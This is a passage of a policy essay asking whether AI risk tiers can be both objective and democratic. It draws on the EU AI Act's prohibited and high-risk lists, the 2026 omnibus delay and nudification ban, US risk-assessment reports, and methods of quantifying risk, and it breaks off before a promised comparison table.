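# Can AI risk tiers be both technically objective and democratically decided?

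## Risk tiers, objectivity and public participation

A risk tier is a category, such as prohibited, high-risk or minimal-risk, that determines which legal duties apply to an AI system or to one use of it. The European Union and Canada, among others, regulate AI this way. People want tiers to be assigned on evidence, so that a system's tier depends on the harm it can do rather than on who lobbied hardest. They also want the public to have a say, because the tiers determine which harms a society will tolerate and who has to bear them. Whether one procedure can satisfy both demands is disputed for AI, as it has long been for chemicals, nuclear waste and crops.

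An employer might use software to score four hundred CVs so that a recruiter reads only the top thirty. The EU's 2024 AI Act has four risk levels, and the European Commission's page *AI Act* places CV-sorting software in the high-risk one. Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy* lists the maker's duties as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, robustness and monitoring after sale. Legislators postponed the start of these duties for makers of such software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission estimates the extra cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each, as Mills reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026).

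If the legislators had banned applicant ranking, as they did emotion recognition in workplaces, the maker could not sell the product in the EU. Mills puts the maximum fine for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. If the legislators had instead classed applicant ranking as minimal-risk, the maker could sell the product immediately. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, but the Act would only encourage the maker to follow a voluntary code.

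The code is identical in all three situations, but the line between tiers is drawn in different places, and a small design choice can determine which side a tool falls on. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, are not strictly binding, but *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that they will influence regulators. Tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates are high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that even if a human formally takes the final decision, a tool may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances. Purely preparatory work, such as classifying documents, can fall outside the tier, as ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification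 of high-risk AI systems* describes. An auditor can count how often recruiters overrule the ranking, but counting can't establish how rare that must be for the tool's influence to be heavy.

### From hazard to decision

Arguments about risk tiers tend to confuse hazard, risk, risk assessment and acceptability judgements. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, however likely or severe. Software that learned from past hiring decisions is a hazard because it can mark women down. Risk, as the AI Act uses the word, is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Two ranking tools can pose the same hazard but different risks if one denies a qualified woman an interview one time in fifty and the other one time in five. Risk assessment estimates these rates and how much the loss matters to the people who suffer it. An acceptability judgement is the decision whether to tolerate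 the risk, reduce it or ban its source, given who bears it and what is gained. In this example, applicants bear the risk and employers save recruiters' time. An engineer can establish the one-in-fifty rate beyond dispute without settling whether it is too high.

In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government, tried to apply this distinction to the work of regulatory agencies. After bitter public disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress wanted to know whether to move the scientific work out of those agencies. The committee's report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, divided the process into risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment had up to four steps: finding out whether a chemical causes an illness, how the risk of illness rises with the dose, how much of the chemical people are exposed to, and how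 large the resulting risk is. Risk management was the choice among regulatory options, which also involves engineering, economics and politics. The report's chapter "The Nature of Risk Assessment" says that this choice requires value judgements about whether a risk is acceptable and a cost reasonable.

The separation the committee recommended was milder than its reputation suggests. The committee asked agencies to draw a clear conceptual distinction and to write assessments that keep scientific findings, and the judgements behind them, apart from political and economic considerations. It advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation because it thought the move would add no knowledge and would slow the work down. It also thought that assessment itself involves judgement. It identified 25 points in the first step, and 13 in the second, where an assessor has to choose how to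 bridge a gap in the evidence, often between several scientifically plausible options.

One of its examples shows how much a single choice can change a risk estimate. Toxicologists give rats high doses, because low doses produce too few tumours to detect, and then use a mathematical model to estimate the effect of a low dose. For one carcinogenic nitrosamine, earlier researchers had used three such models to find the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Two models gave 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, and the third gave 2.7, about ninety times the lowest figure. Experiments could not show which model was right. Several models fit the animal data reasonably well, and even the largest study on record, with 24,000 animals, was designed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%, while agencies worry about risks as small as one in 100,000. An assessor who picks the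 most cautious model because she would rather overprotect people has made a policy choice in the half of the process that was supposed to be factual. (Philosophers discuss this as inductive risk, the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The consequences of such an error bear on how much evidence to demand.) The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to state them openly.

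Thirteen years later, a second committee of the Council went further in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996). Its task was to improve the last step of risk assessment, in which analysts summarize their findings for decision-makers. The opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, rejected the view that this step is a summary, because even a good summary doesn't help if the research addressed the wrong questions. For example, in 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency finished a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, which drew on an estimated $1 billion of research and concentrated on how much cancer a given dose causes. Much of its likely use was in decisions such as where to put waste incinerators, where dioxin is one chemical among many and residents might care more about whether their town already had its share of toxic sites.

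A hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, was controversial for a decade. Experts assessed its risks before, during and after construction but failed to persuade a number of local groups, including public health officials. The analysis eventually covered some of the residents' worries, about accidents during start-up and the transport of waste, but never covered others. Opponents feared that a new incinerator would encourage industry to produce more hazardous waste. They also suspected that by the time test burns gave a definitive answer, so much money would have been spent that the government could no longer refuse a permit. Better toxicology could not resolve these two worries because neither was based on a mistake about toxicology.

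In the National Academies' *Principles for Risk Characterization*, the committee proposed a remedy it called an analytic-deliberative process. This combines analysis, meaning systematic scientific study, with deliberation, meaning discussion in which specialists, officials and affected people weigh reasons together. Deliberation would frame the analysis, analysis would inform the deliberation, and both would be repeated. Affected people would help decide which harms to study and which assumptions to use where data are lacking. The committee said that organisations should presume they need both kinds of work at every step, and that anyone who wants to restrict participation should have to justify it. It allowed routine decisions to follow a standing procedure, and it insisted on protecting analysts from political pressure. The committee's cases strongly support the claim that narrow analysis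 fails to settle disputes of this kind, but they are much weaker evidence that deliberation would have settled them.

### Three meanings of "objective"

People who want objective risk tiers may mean any of three things by "objective". A result has value-free objectivity if it doesn't depend on any judgement about what matters. A method has procedural objectivity if it gives the same result whoever applies it. The people who judge are impartial if they have no stake in the result.

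A risk measure can be procedurally objective without being value-free. Fischhoff and Willis, in *Adolescent Vulnerability*, compare two measures of how deadly a threat is, the number of deaths and the years of life lost. Both are procedurally objective, because two analysts who use the same mortality tables and the same unit will get the same number. But counting lost years gives more weight to a teenager's death than to a pensioner's, which moves car accidents up the list and hardened arteries down. Both measures also rank drugs lower than a measure that included misery would, because drugs cause more misery than death. Fischhoff and Willis observe that the choice of unit expresses a value even when people don't notice they are making it.

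The 1983 committee recommended something similar for chemicals. Under its "inference guidelines", agencies would agree in advance which model to use when the evidence permits several. Every assessor would then reach the same figure, but the choice of model would still reflect a preference for caution or boldness, made once for all cases.

Impartial people can disagree. Ten toxicologists with no ties to industry may well split over whether a benign tumour in a rat should count as evidence of cancer, because some benign tumours turn malignant and some do not. People with a stake in the outcome can also be accurate. The maker of a ranking tool has a large stake in the tool's risk tier, yet it can count the women in the top thirty as accurately as anyone.

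The preface to the 1983 report claims impartiality without the other properties. In it, the committee's chairman called its judgements "necessarily subjective" and added that the members had tried to be impartial. The members included a man from the chemical company American Cyanamid and another from the United Auto Workers, so this was impartiality through balancing stakes against each other rather than through having none.

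Much of the disagreement over AI risk tiers comes from confusing these meanings of "objective". A regulator presents the result of a fixed formula as neutral, when the formula is procedurally objective at best. A critic finds the value judgement in the formula and concludes that the result is arbitrary, although anyone could reproduce it.

### Who takes part, and with what power

"Public participation" is at least as broad a term. Its forms differ in who takes part, how much participants learn before they speak, and what happens to their input.

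| Form | Who takes part | How informed they are | What power they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Whoever chooses to reply to an open call | As informed as they arrive; companies and campaigners may know the subject well | The authority reads the comments and decides |
| Survey | People whom researchers sample, often to match the population | Usually little more than the question tells them | None directly |
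| Mini-public | A small group of residents, chosen by lot to resemble the population | They hear evidence, question experts and deliberate | They recommend |
| Seat for affected people | Those who bear the risk, or their representatives | They learn alongside the analysts and bring knowledge of their own | They shape the work but can lose the decision |
| Veto for affected people | The same people | Varies | They can stop the project |

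Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies are mini-publics. Participatory technology assessment is any organised study of a technology's likely effects in which both lay people and specialists take part.

Public participation involves a trade-off between breadth and depth. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) contrasts surveys and public comments, which can reach many people, with structured discussion among a few, which takes more time and more contact with experts. The 2019 French Citizens' Convention on Climate used both approaches. Its organisers drew 150 people by lot to reflect the country's mix of sex, age, education, background and location, paid them, and gave them seven sessions with legal and technical experts over several months. Everyone else could submit suggestions through an online platform. More than 1,000 came in, and the 150 members did not have time to consider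 them thoroughly.

The convention also shows that participants can have less power in practice than they were promised. The French president said he would submit its proposals "without a filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or enact them directly as regulation. The members produced 149 proposals. The government's 2021 climate law drew on them but, as Ter-Minassian recounts, weakened several of the main ones. Some members also felt that the experts were steering them, so it may be hard for members to be both well informed and independent.

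Unver finds that participation in AI governance typically stops at consultation, where it exists at all. The Commission, for example, published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems for stakeholders to comment on. The 1996 committee proposed a fuller role for the public. Deliberation would start before an agency had a proposal to defend, and affected people would work with experts and officials as "equally valid contributors". The committee added that some of them would need money for travel, time and technical help.

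### Three answers

One view is that making a risk tier objective, in any worthwhile sense, conflicts with deciding it democratically. Ter-Minassian sets out a version of this view from *Le goût du vrai*, a book by the French physicist Étienne Klein. In this version, scientific results come from testing rather than agreement, and science has to give expert knowledge more weight, whereas democracy weighs every voice equally. Her example is the Covid-19 lockdowns, where epidemiologists' advice overrode public opinion. The example is imperfect, because epidemiology can't determine how much schooling to give up for fewer infections. A concern for democracy can also lead to the view that the two aims conflict. Unver argues that when expert bodies decide what risk is acceptable under the AI Act, they turn political choices into technical ones. If the aims do conflict, we should expect tiers to depart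 from the measurements wherever the public gains influence over them, and public opinion to have no effect wherever experts hold firm.

A more comfortable answer is that experts supply the facts and the public supplies the values. This builds on the 1983 distinction, though the committee left the value judgements to regulatory agencies under their statutes, not to the public directly. Fischhoff and Willis describe the two stages as estimating the threats and then deciding how much weight each deserves, but they treat this as a starting point that experience has complicated. The division would work for tiers if experts could finish their estimates without knowing whose values would be applied to them, and if citizens could then rank or weigh the harms without reopening the estimates. The nitrosamine figures are a problem for this view, although its defenders can reply that published guidelines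 keep the choices behind such figures few and visible.

The remaining answer, from 1996, is that the two kinds of work have to be interleaved, because deciding what to measure already involves values and people often do not know what they think of a risk until they have seen evidence about it. Interleaving is slow and costly, and it gives anyone with a strong interest a chance to influence the estimates as well as the decision. It would be worth the time and money if affected people changed what the analysts measured, the measurements changed some of those people's minds, and the resulting tier differed from the one either group would have chosen alone.

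## How the European Union filled its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses

The AI Act sorts most systems by list rather than by formula. A company that sells a CV-ranking tool, for example, checks whether the tool's purpose is among the uses that legislators have banned or called high-risk. A clear list can be procedurally objective, because two lawyers who look up the same use should find the same tier. But people chose every entry, so whether the tiers are objective or democratic in any deeper sense depends on who those people were and what they based their choices on.

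### How the lists work

Article 5 contains the bans. The European Commission counts nine, including bans on social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, and recognising emotions in workplaces and schools. Eight took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

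Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through product safety law, if the system is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third-party conformity assessment (a check that the product meets legal requirements). AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second is through Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each entry briefly describes a purpose, such as filtering job applications or assessing creditworthiness. The Act defines risk by probability and severity, but no entry includes a figure for either.

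Because the entries describe purposes, much depends on the purpose declared by the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name). This invites risk hacking, which means choosing definitions or data that put one's own system in a lower tier. The European Commission tries to prevent the crudest version in its draft guidelines. If a provider's sales material shows a general office assistant shortlisting job candidates, excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not keep the assistant out of the high-risk tier. But the provider still makes the initial assessment, and national market surveillance authorities supervise it.

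Providers also decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt. Under Article 6(3), a system whose use is listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives as examples a narrow procedural task, purely preparatory work, and improving something a person has already finished. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, and must register the system in an EU database.

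The exemption never covers profiling, which EU data protection law defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. Osborne Clarke observes that recruitment and credit systems usually do some profiling, so a CV-ranking tool is unlikely to qualify even if recruiters seldom follow its advice. The rule replaces a question of degree (how much the tool influences the recruiter) with a yes-or-no question (whether it profiles people). This is easier to apply consistently, but it means that even good evidence that a profiling tool has little influence can't change its tier.

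Legislators expected Annex III to go out of date. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments meet, objects. A new use has to fall within one of the eight existing areas and has to be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission has to weigh eleven criteria, which include:

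- how widely people use the system and how autonomously it acts
- whether it has already caused harm or serious concern
- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could reach
- whether those people can opt out, and whether they are in a weaker position than whoever uses the system on them
- how easily someone can reverse the outcome
- how large and how likely the benefits are.

The Commission may also remove a use if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

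These criteria mix risk assessment with judgements about which risks are acceptable. Analysts can measure how many people use a system, but deciding how far a benefit offsets a harm takes judgement, and the Act gives no weights for combining the two. Two careful officials could apply all eleven criteria and disagree, so the assessment is not even procedurally objective. The benchmark is also partly circular, because the Commission has to compare a new use with uses that legislators put on the list by negotiation. The criterion about existing harm does let the public contribute, because the Commission can count documented allegations as evidence.

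The Commission can't add a ban by delegated act. Only Parliament and the Council, legislating together, can change Article 5.

### Who chose the entries

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, which set out policy options ahead of a law. It proposed mandatory requirements only for high-risk applications, identified by two tests. Significant risks had to be likely in the sector, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use had to be risky as well. A hospital's appointment-booking software would meet only the first test. As an exception, the Commission proposed to treat AI used in hiring as high-risk in every sector, because employment is important to individuals and to equality at work. The Commission had therefore made CV-sorting software a candidate for the high-risk tier before the public could comment.

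The European Commission published the White Paper together with a public consultation and reports receiving over 1,200 replies to an online questionnaire. Citizens sent 406 of them, about a third. According to early results in Wahl's *Commission*, a news item in the European criminal law journal *eucrim*, 90% of all respondents feared that AI would violate fundamental rights, 42.5% wanted to limit new rules to high-risk applications, and 30.6% were sceptical of such a limit.

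Of the businesses that replied, 55% favoured limiting mandatory duties to high-risk uses, compared with 39% of the citizens. People who answer a Commission questionnaire about AI are unusual, so these figures don't estimate what Europeans in general thought. But among those who replied, the businesses that would bear the duties liked the limit more than the citizens the duties were supposed to protect. The Commission kept the limit in its proposal, apart from some lighter transparency duties, though not necessarily because of the business replies, since it had favoured the limit before the consultation.

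Critics object that the questionnaire offered the risk-based approach as the only option. Respondents could argue for a wider or narrower scope, but not for a different kind of law, such as one that gives everyone the same rights against any automated decision. Some organisations got round this in their written submissions. The Open Society European Policy Institute (2021), the EU policy arm of a foundation that funds human rights groups, opposed regulating only "high risk" scenarios and asked for a wider law that would counter all forms of discrimination, rejecting the boundary that the consultation was supposed to help draw. The critics have a point, although a questionnaire about a draft policy will nearly always be built around that policy. The kind of deliberation the 1996 committee recommended would have had to begin before the White Paper.

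The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, with four prohibited practices and a first version of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Parliament and the Council then negotiated changes to both lists.

The rules on emotion recognition changed considerably between the 2021 proposal and the final law. The proposal would have required employers only to inform the people exposed to it, while classifying some police and border uses as high-risk. In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban it in policing, border control, workplaces and education. The final law bans it in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifies it as high-risk elsewhere.

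The legislators gave two reasons for the ban in a recital, one of the numbered statements of reasons before a law's articles. The scientific reason was that the systems may not be reliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The other was the imbalance of power between employer and employee, or school and pupil. Researchers could test the scientific claim, but if it is true, it applies equally to police interviews, where the technology remained legal. The imbalance of power doesn't explain the difference either, because a suspect is hardly in a stronger position than an employee. The most likely explanation is a bargain between Parliament, which wanted all the bans, and national governments, which run the police.

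In their negotiating position of December 2022, the governments had already added risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance to Annex III, where it has stayed. They also removed three uses that the Commission had listed: deepfake detection by the police, crime analytics, and checking whether travel documents are genuine. Parliament tried to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms and failed. Insurers that use AI to price these policies now have high-risk duties, but Annex III imposes none on platforms for deciding what tens of millions of people see. One possible defence is that another EU law covers platforms, which is a reason based on how to divide work between laws rather than on a measurement of harm.

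In the opinion piece *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) argues that this process sidelined citizens. Alrawi calls the consultations largely inaccessible to ordinary people and non-profit groups, and says that industry associations such as DigitalEurope influenced the Act's language. The claim about access is too strong for the 2020 consultation, in which 406 citizens replied, but they replied only once, at the start, to questions about general policy. Emotion recognition and insurance changed tiers years later, in negotiations between institutions, where citizens can't follow every draft as an association with permanent staff in Brussels can. Alrawi proposes citizens' assemblies, town halls or workshops before each country adopts its AI plan, with special efforts to reach migrants, rural residents and people on low incomes.

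### Where the Act requires participation

Many judgements remain after a system has been given its tier, and the Act leaves most of them to companies. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 27 requires certain deployers (organisations that use a system rather than make it) to assess its impact on fundamental rights. Neither article requires the provider or deployer to consult the people affected.

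For *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (2025), Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues searched the Act's 180 recitals for words such as "stakeholder", "affected" and "consult". They found such words in 101 recitals and read the rest by hand in case the search had missed something. They kept the twelve recitals that described actual participation between the companies or authorities responsible for a system and the people who use it or are subject to it. Two researchers coded each of these for who should involve whom, when and how, and the team then compared them with the Act's corresponding articles.

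Eight of the twelve recitals suggest informing people, five suggest consulting or involving them (one recital does both), and none proposes sharing decisions with them. The duties to inform mostly reappear in binding articles, such as an employer's duty to tell workers that it will use a high-risk system on them, but the suggestions to consult do not. Recital 65 says that a provider choosing risk-management measures should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", and recital 96 says that a deployer assessing fundamental rights "could involve" them. Recitals aren't binding, and the corresponding articles, 9 and 27, don't mention participation. Ullstein and colleagues found an explicit suggestion of stakeholder participation in only one article, Article 95, which is about voluntary codes of conduct.

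This was a deliberate choice. In its 2023 position, Parliament wanted most deployers to involve representatives of the affected groups, as far as possible, in the assessment that became Article 27. In the final law, recital 96 says only that deployers "could" involve them. Ullstein and colleagues note that legislators sometimes use recitals for compromises when they can't agree on binding text, and this seems to be an example. EU data protection law goes slightly further. Under its Article 35, an organisation that assesses the impact of data processing must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". That qualification gives organisations plenty of room not to ask, but those that don't may have to explain why.

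The Act does allow participation. Ullstein and colleagues found 29 passages, mostly in the duties for high-risk systems, where outsiders could contribute something that a company's own team lacks. One concerns how much remaining risk is acceptable. The maker of the CV-ranking tool could ask rejected applicants whether wrongly turning away one qualified woman in fifty is tolerable. If it doesn't, its own staff, who have an interest in selling the tool, decide the most value-laden question in the procedure, although the authorities can review their work.

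The AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives advice, is the only standing body for outside interests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and one from a Portuguese AI analytics company to represent commercial views. The American committee of 1983 also sought balance by seating opposed interests together. The forum can bring in organised groups, but a benefit claimant or a job applicant takes part only through a representative.

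### The guidelines of 2026

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification with practical examples. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, the Commission held a first consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025. It published its draft on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, a deadline it later extended to 23 July. In September the Commission's help desk page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described the guidelines as a draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

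The draft shows how much officials can change a tier by interpretation. In it, the Commission says that whether AI in a product is high-risk under the product route depends on whether the product faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale. This includes cases where manufacturers check the product themselves but must apply harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Many manufacturers had assumed that AI in a product they could check without an outside body would not be high-risk under this route. Osborne Clarke expects the Commission's reading to bring substantially more systems into the high-risk tier. No legislator voted on the phrase "enhanced regulatory scrutiny", but the EU's Court of Justice could overrule the Commission's reading.

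Some of the examples depend on facts that engineers can establish by testing what happens when a system fails. A system that times lift doors may be a safety component even if its purpose is efficiency, because a malfunction could injure someone. A smart thermostat that fails only leaves people cold or with a higher bill. But someone had to decide that a high heating bill is not the kind of harm that counts. That decision is reasonable for product safety, but it may seem less reasonable to a pensioner paying for heating in winter.

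The Commission invited comments from citizens, companies, public authorities and academics. But the draft has 451 numbered paragraphs in three documents, and a useful comment requires some knowledge of product law, which providers have a direct financial reason to acquire. The Commission will mostly learn from consultation on a text like this where companies think the line is unclear or expensive. That is worth knowing, but the Commission will learn little about which harms the public will tolerate.

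### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to simplify the Act. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The legislators said they postponed the duties because standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. They did not base the decision on a finding that the systems were safer than they had thought. The standards were indeed late. The Commission had requested them in May 2023 from two European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. By October 2026 the bodies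 had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

The CV-ranking tool kept its high-risk label throughout, but the label will have few consequences until December 2027. Some tools may be exempt for longer, because a provider that lawfully put a model on the market before a cut-off date can keep selling it without the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A rejected applicant has the same interest in the tool's accuracy whether the tool is old or new, so the exemption makes sense only as a way to spare companies the cost of rebuilding products they already sell.

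The amendment also changed which AI systems count as high-risk under the product route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The legislators also removed machinery from the products directly subject to the Act's high-risk duties. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If it does this well, factory workers will be as safe as before. The stated reasons for the move were to reduce overlap between laws and simplify the framework for manufacturers, so again the change did not require a new estimate of how often machines hurt people.

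### How nudification became a prohibited use

The same amendment contains the only new bans since 2024, and the Commission had not proposed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and Parliament each added a version in March 2026. Between the Commission's proposal and those additions, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had made sexualised images of real people without their consent. An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, *EU strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), describes global outrage over the images. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission, two British regulators and the Irish data protection authority each opened formal investigations in connection with AI-made sexualised images.

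Spain proposed a ban to the other governments. Their replies are in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working paper with written comments from 21 member states. Belgium supported Spain's aim but didn't want it to delay the rest of the package. Ireland and Slovenia were in favour; Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended effects, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws. Finland opposed adding new prohibitions, because they would push adoption closer to August, when the high-risk duties were due to start, and companies needed notice. These four governments argued about timing and drafting, and in their comments none denied that the images were harmful or asked how common they were.

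In Parliament, a coalition of 57 members pushed for the ban, and centre-right and centre-left groups agreed on it on 11 March, as The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports. Parliament and the governments reached a joint deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers approve nudifier app ban in AI omnibus package* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. This was fast for EU law. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission published a proposal that didn't contain it.

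The legislators drew the ban quite narrowly. One clause covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity made without that person's explicit consent, but not cartoonish depictions of a person's body. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. A user, whether a person or an organisation, breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks it if the system is intended for this, as "nudification" apps are. A provider also breaks it if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly make such material without significant technical modification and the provider hasn't installed reasonable and adequate safeguards.

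The rule about safeguards makes measurement part of what looks like a purely moral decision. Suppose testers send a general image generator 10,000 requests to undress a real person, and its filters fail 3 times, or 300 times. The testers can report either rate with some confidence. The law requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, and the European Union explains in a recital that they should match the state of the art and prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Neither the law nor the recital sets an acceptable failure rate. Someone will have to decide whether 3 in 10,000 is low enough, and that decision will determine whether a product with millions of users is banned or merely regulated.

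The recitals describe the harm in words, with no number of victims or images and no estimate of probability. The legislators called intimate images of this kind sexual violence, particularly against women, and referred to serious and lasting psychological harm, widespread use and abuse "at scale". The non-profit AI Forensics had counted images made with Grok, but the recitals don't cite its count. The EU's data protection authorities gave their formal opinion on the package on 20 January 2026, before either institution had adopted a ban.

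The value of estimating the probability of harm depends on the system. An app whose only function is to digitally undress people without their consent does harm whenever it works as intended, so an estimate would add almost nothing. A general image generator has many legitimate uses, and strict filters will block some of them. A legislator deciding how strict to make the filters would benefit from knowing how often people abuse the system and how much each safeguard helps. The EU's legislators left providers and regulators to work that out.

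### Whether an outcry and a vote amount to participation

The case for calling the ban democratic is fairly strong. Many people were angry about a specific harm, elected politicians took up the cause, and an elected parliament and 27 governments changed the law. Voters can punish those politicians if they got it wrong. The public had more effect here than in the 2020 consultation, because its anger led to a ban on a use that the Commission had left off the list. The legislators also considered freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and they made exceptions for consent, medical use and safety testing.

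A defender of the ban could add that acceptability judgements are supposed to be made this way. A citizens' jury isn't needed to decide whether people may make sexual images of their neighbours. When almost everyone agrees, a vote by elected representatives is quicker and cheaper than deliberation, and it produces binding law, which mini-publics usually can't.

But the outcry wasn't one of the forms of participation described earlier. Nobody sampled the public, gave people evidence or asked what they would give up for stricter filters. Victims had no formal role in drafting the ban, though some may have influenced individual politicians. Public anger is also a poor guide to which risks deserve attention, because it depends on what people can see. The Grok images were on a social network, where anyone could see them and immediately understand the harm. When a tool ranks women slightly lower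 for four hundred jobs, most of them will never know because there is nothing comparable to see.

The vote is hard to read as a judgement on risk. On 16 June members of Parliament approved a package that banned nudification systems and postponed the high-risk duties. A member who wanted the ban but opposed the delay had to decide which mattered more, so the size of the majority is weak evidence of support for either measure. The public outcry over Grok concerned only the ban, and there is no reason to think that the people who were angry also wanted to give makers of recruitment software another sixteen months to comply.

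The delay also affects people who have suffered a well-documented harm. Alrawi recounts how the Dutch tax authorities, relying on an algorithmic system, falsely accused Franciska Manuputty, a single mother, of childcare benefits fraud. They ordered her to repay €30,000, and she came to depend on food banks. AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits is in Annex III, so its providers and users will have high-risk duties from December 2027. For systems that public authorities already use before the cut-off date, the European Commission gives a deadline of 2 August 2030.

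## Calculating a tier: the EU's definition of risk, Canada's questionnaire and the computing threshold

The EU's lists of banned and high-risk uses contain no risk scores, but the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which seems to suggest that tiers could be calculated. If regulators could develop a complete formula, the maker of a CV-ranking tool and its harshest critic would get the same tier from the same figures, and lobbyists could dispute little except those figures.

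Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from its 2021 impact assessment to its later guidelines. The Commission will still have to assess risk when it adds a use to Annex III, as will a provider when it claims an exemption under Article 6(3). To express that risk as a number, they would need to choose which event to count, a unit for severity, and a rule for combining severity with probability.

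### Which event, and in what unit

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations. The probability of harm in a single conversation is 0.000001, which almost anyone would call low. The probability of at least one harm in a year with ten million conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 0.99995, assuming the conversations are independent. The analyst's choice between these two events changes the probability but not the number of people who get the bad advice, which is ten a year on average. Someone deciding whether to ask the chatbot about a rash will care about the first probability, and a health ministry will care about the second.

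Gasiola and colleagues make a similar point about social media. One post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but the effect builds up over thousands of posts. A regulator who counts harm per user per year may therefore report a large risk where a platform that counts harm per post will report a small one.

Analysts who agree on which event to measure can still disagree about its probability. Some harms, such as a terrorist building a bioweapon with an AI system's help, are too rare to have a measured rate. Even for common harms, analysts can draw different estimates from the same results. Suppose a provider tests its system 300 times and sees no harm. A frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, could report zero. A Bayesian, who updates a prior estimate, would report something above zero. A cautious analyst might report just under 1%, the highest rate that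 the tests can't rule out with 95% confidence. Toxicologists faced the same kind of choice with the nitrosamine.

Severity is even harder to measure. Analysts often convert harms into money, which works tolerably well for some harms. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But a house may be worth much more to the family living there than its market price, and freedom of expression has no market price. The Commission said in its 2021 impact assessment that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

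Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead of pricing them. When a court decides that, say, data protection outweighs the freedom to run a business in a particular case, it adds a comparison, and an observer could work out an order from many such cases. Other researchers have proposed coarse scales from low to very high. Ranks avoid the need to value a fair trial in euros, but they cause a problem at the next step.

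### Combining probability and severity

The most familiar rule for combining the two is expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible harmful event, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity. The analyst multiplies probability by severity for each event and adds up the results. The sum is an average in the sense that each harm's severity is weighted by its probability.

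Two invented systems, each with one possible harm, show what the rule does. In the table, one regulator calls a system high-risk if its expected risk exceeds 0.8. Another ignores probability and calls a system high-risk if the severity of its harm exceeds 100.

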